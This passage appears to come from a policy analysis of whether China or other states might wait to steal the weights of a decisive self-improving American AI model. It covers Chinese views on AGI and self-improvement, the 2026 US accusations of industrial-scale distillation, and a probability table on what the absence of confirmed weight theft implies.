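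Chinese developers talk more about building self-improving AI than about its dangers. At a state-backed technology forum in March 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads work on Xiaomi's AI model, told policymakers and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported the speech alongside the argument that the first country or company with self-improving AI would gain an unassailable lead. Chinese developers have therefore had ample opportunity to hear the case for a decisive model, though Luo's remarks do not endorse it.

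Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, develops the GLM models. Its co-founder Tang Jie calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that builds them, a critical path to AGI. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang also sees new risks for human oversight. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to Thibodeau. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

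Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese AI companies increasingly expect AGI but not superintelligence. An AI system about as capable as a person would be very valuable, but rivals could match it, and Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive lead depends on AI far beyond human ability. In the timing model, a state that expected only AGI would therefore value the later theft much less and have less reason to wait for it. But a company that plans for AI to do its research already accepts most of the argument for superintelligence, and Thibodeau warns that opinion can shift quickly.

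Experts on China disagree about how far it has already shifted. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) consulted a dozen of them. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic think tank, described himself as an outlier for believing that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people think. DeepSeek and Moonshot name AGI as a goal, and other companies discuss self-improvement when they report earnings. Chorzempa also thinks these companies see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hard problems of safety and security to the Americans and then build on the solutions. That strategy only makes sense if they expect that the leader will not pull away for good.

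### A slower kind of self-improvement

Chinese scientists often mean something different by self-improvement. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, describes a common view that intelligence has to come partly from the physical world. A model would control a robot, predict the results of its actions, and learn from what actually happens. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that AI cannot keep improving on a fixed stock of data, because the data contains only what people have already expressed.

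The idea that AGI will have to cope with physical surroundings and other people, as well as data, has reached the top of the Chinese Communist Party. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor who holds this view, briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi Jinping.

Robots need time to move around and gather experience, so this loop would run much more slowly than a software-only loop. A theft would also be unlikely to prove decisive, because stolen American weights could supply the language and reasoning but not years of data from Chinese factories, and no single model would complete the process. A state that held this view would take useful models as they became available.

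Qian suspects that China's shortage of chips helped make the theory popular there. If automated coding were the main route to AGI, China's lack of computing power would be a severe handicap, whereas a route through robots would favour its manufacturers. American companies have plenty of chips and tend to expect an intelligence explosion driven by computing power. Each theory suits its country's existing strengths, which is a reason to distrust both as forecasts and to expect China's to change if its supply of chips does.

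A company can also automate its research without a theory about it. In February 2026 the Chinese developer MiniMax reported that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code, though its Chinese peers widely regard it as a commercial firm with no ambition to build AGI. Anthropic reported a similar share in May, although the companies may count differently. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither MiniMax nor the institute used the term "recursive self-improvement". Qian concludes that analysts who search Chinese documents for the term will misjudge how hard China is pushing.

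### What Beijing puts first

Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it changes everything. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for exploring paths toward AGI, and treats this separately from general-purpose models. But the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and the government's 2026 AI agenda prioritizes concrete targets for putting AI to use. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says China aims to solve practical development problems.

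Sheehan told Thompson that China's biggest AI policy of recent years is "AI+", which means adding AI to manufacturing, scientific research and many other fields. Sheehan thinks China's leaders now care about AI more than any other technology, but value it for what it does for other industries. Americans, by contrast, tend to ask whether each new result means AGI is close. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise attributes Chinese developers' choice of goals other than AGI to Beijing's priorities and the constraints on the industry.

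Party writing for officials shows the same priorities, as in Yang Jianlei's *As AI Grows Stronger, What Do We Need More?* (Red Flag Manuscripts, 2026). Yang calls AI a new "tool of production" and dismisses talk of digital life. Yang lists China's advantages as abundant electricity, a complete industrial base, a huge number of places to use AI, plentiful data and a state that can concentrate resources, and its main weaknesses as advanced chips and a habit of following others. Yang writes that China is good at improving methods others have invented, and so has to catch up whenever one generation of technology replaces another.

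Yang's worry is about whole methods, such as the deep learning behind today's AI, rather than versions of a model, so it doesn't imply a belief in decisive generations. A country would need researchers and original ideas to lead the next change of method, so stealing one company's weights would not fix the weakness.

Some Chinese writers also believe the gap is closing without any theft. Zhou (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, says China is catching up faster and the difference at the frontier keeps shrinking. Zhou cites favourable examples, including Kimi K3's fourth place among 189 models on one index and a cybersecurity test on which GLM-5.3 beat Claude Mythos 5. On Epoch AI's combined measure of cyber skills, however, GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind the best closed models. Even if Zhou is too optimistic, a government that shared this view would see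 less to gain from theft.

In Thompson's article, Sheehan recounts US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that everything is over if America loses to China in AI, because a superintelligent China could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan doubts this and says that nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept. Chinese leaders also hear such remarks, and they might dismiss them as an excuse for restricting chip exports or wonder whether the Americans know something they don't.

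China's AI+ policy is reasonably strong evidence of what Beijing wants, because reorganising whole industries is far too expensive to do as a disguise. But the policy is weak evidence about whether Beijing also plans to steal a model. Such a plan would involve a few people and cost almost nothing by comparison, so a government could put adoption first and still keep the plan in reserve.

### The dispute over distillation

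On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made their most detailed public accusation about Chinese AI. They allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have collected billions of tokens of output from American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the developers' terms, and used them to train their own models. The agencies call this the core of the companies' strategy and believe it greatly shortened their development. They also say the Chinese government was probably aware of it, which is a weaker charge than saying it ordered it.

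Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House had made a similar accusation in April. OpenAI and Anthropic had complained about Chinese companies earlier in the year. The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the accusations that spring, saying Beijing "attaches great importance" to intellectual property, according to TechRadar.

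Chinese officials gave a fuller answer in private. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a July meeting in Chengdu where American officials warned that some of the copying could be intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but they promised nothing specific.

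Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In them, Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but does not instruct companies to distil American models. Some of the projects described in the research papers are small. In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. The team warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

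The two sides disagree most about how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Fedasiuk is closer to the second view. He credits DeepSeek's January 2025 efficiency breakthrough mainly to a change in how it used reinforcement learning, and he regards Moonshot's work on swarms of AI agents as the company's own. He expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

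Token counts alone do not show how much a model gained from distillation. At the rate Chan and colleagues estimate, OpenAI's chips generate ten billion tokens in less than a minute and a half. Ten billion is a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens used to train a large model, so distillation cannot have replaced most of the training. But a few thousand good solutions to hard problems can teach a model far more than the same amount of ordinary text.

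Claude Mythos Preview offers a rough test of how much distillation matters, because Anthropic kept it off general sale, which made it hard to distil. Open models took more than six months to approach its cyber skills, compared with an average lag of about four months on general tests. The longer lag fits the idea that distillation matters a lot. But on tests with private questions, open models are 8 to 10 months behind even when the closed models are on sale, so the lag behind Mythos may only show that cyber skills are hard to fake. The American official's claim is plausible but unproved.

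The value of stealing an American model depends on how much Chinese developers rely on the outputs of American models. If they depend on these outputs, an American company could open a large gap by keeping its best model to itself, and stealing that model would be worth much more. If they rely mainly on their own engineering, the gap should stay small and a theft would gain them little.

### Why copying does not rule out waiting

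The continuous view predicts steady copying. If every model is soon out of date, a follower should take what it can from each one and move on to the next. Chinese developers seem to do this, and they do not limit themselves to the most capable models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described training a small model on plans written by GPT-4o, which was well behind the frontier by then.

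A state that was waiting to steal a decisive model would also want its companies to copy existing ones. Distilling a model that is on sale doesn't use up any secret access the state has to the weights, so the state loses very little by it. Distillation also helps the state prepare, because it would need skilled developers to run and improve a stolen model. We should therefore expect Chinese companies to copy models whether or not China expects a decisive one, and seeing them do so should hardly change anyone's estimate of what China believes.

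Companies distil models to sell cheaper products, while an intelligence service would presumably steal weights on the orders of a few leaders. DeepSeek's behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what those leaders think about superintelligence.

Distillation on this scale is a small sign against a coordinated plan to wait, because it has alarmed Washington and drawn attention to the security of American AI companies. A government saving its access for one crucial theft would want those companies to feel safe, and might have told its own firms to be less conspicuous. Chinese officials offered no such restraint in Chengdu. But they may not have connected the two issues, and the measures that stop distillation are largely separate from those that protect weights.

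### Whether any state has stolen frontier weights

Headlines about China "stealing" American AI usually refer to distillation, not to theft of weights. The American accusations of April and September 2026 also concerned distillation, so they do not change the finding of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that there was no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the September advisory the government's most detailed public account of how Chinese developers extract the outputs of American models, and its summary includes no accusation that anyone took weights.

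The closest official case to the theft of a frontier model's weights involved trade secrets instead. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, Axios reports. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found the engineer, Linwei Ding, guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

No official source cited here confirms that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. However, no finding for 2026 is as broad as the one covering the period up to December 2025. An advisory about distillation would not necessarily have mentioned a separate theft, and an agency that knew of one might not disclose it, to protect its sources. A company might not know that its weights had been stolen, because copying them leaves the originals in place.

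### What silence reveals

At least four kinds of state could explain the absence of a confirmed theft of weights: one that has no interest in stealing them, one that would like to but cannot, one that has access and is waiting, and one that steals whenever it can. The table shows how this absence should change the mind of an analyst who starts by considering the four equally likely. It assumes that a state of the fourth kind would have a 40% chance of avoiding public exposure so far, and that the others would certainly avoid it.

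| Kind of state | Probability before | Chance of no confirmed theft | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 25% | 100% | 29% |
| Interested but unable | 25% | 100% | 29% |
| Able and waiting | 25% | 100% | 29% |
| Steals whenever it can | 25% | 40% | 12% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Silence makes it less likely that a state is a frequent thief and more likely that it is any other kind, including a patient thief. Because a patient thief and an uninterested state are equally likely to stay quiet, only other evidence can change the ratio between those two probabilities, however many quiet years pass.

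Other evidence is hard to find and often ambiguous. An intruder found to have reached a company's model weights without taking them might be waiting for a later model, or might have run out of time. A government that stockpiles chips might plan to run a stolen model or to train its own. Unusual interest in how much of its research a company has automated with AI would be stronger evidence of waiting, because a government planning to steal the decisive model has to know when it arrives. But any government worried about an intelligence explosion would want the same information.

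Public statements also don't distinguish a state that is uninterested in advanced AI from one that is waiting to steal it. A state planning theft would want to look uninterested, so an official who calls AI a tool for industry could be speaking for either. Most Chinese statements about AI are meant for investors, local governments or foreign diplomats. They help show what many people in China believe, but probably very few of those people would decide whether to steal a model.

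There is much less evidence about other states. The September advisory names only Chinese companies, and Russia's failed theft in *AI 2027* is fiction. It would be a mistake to assume that every government reasons as China does. A state with few chips could do little with a model built for AI research, however good it was, but it could use a model with strong cyber skills almost immediately. Such a state might have no reason to wait for an intelligence explosion, even if it firmly expected one.

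A government that doubts AGI can also change its mind. In a December 2025 podcast quoted by Qian, the policy analyst Dean Ball was relieved that China did not seem convinced about AGI, but feared what it might do if it became convinced late, when catching up would cost more. A state that became convinced late would lack the access that a patient thief had kept ready. If stealing the decisive model would stay useful for a year on average, a thief that needs three months succeeds about 80% of the time, while one that starts from nothing and needs a year succeeds half the time. If stealing it would stay useful for only three months, the chance for the state starting from nothing falls to 20%. A state that sincerely has no interest in stealing weights today is therefore less dangerous than a patient thief, but either could still steal a decisive model.
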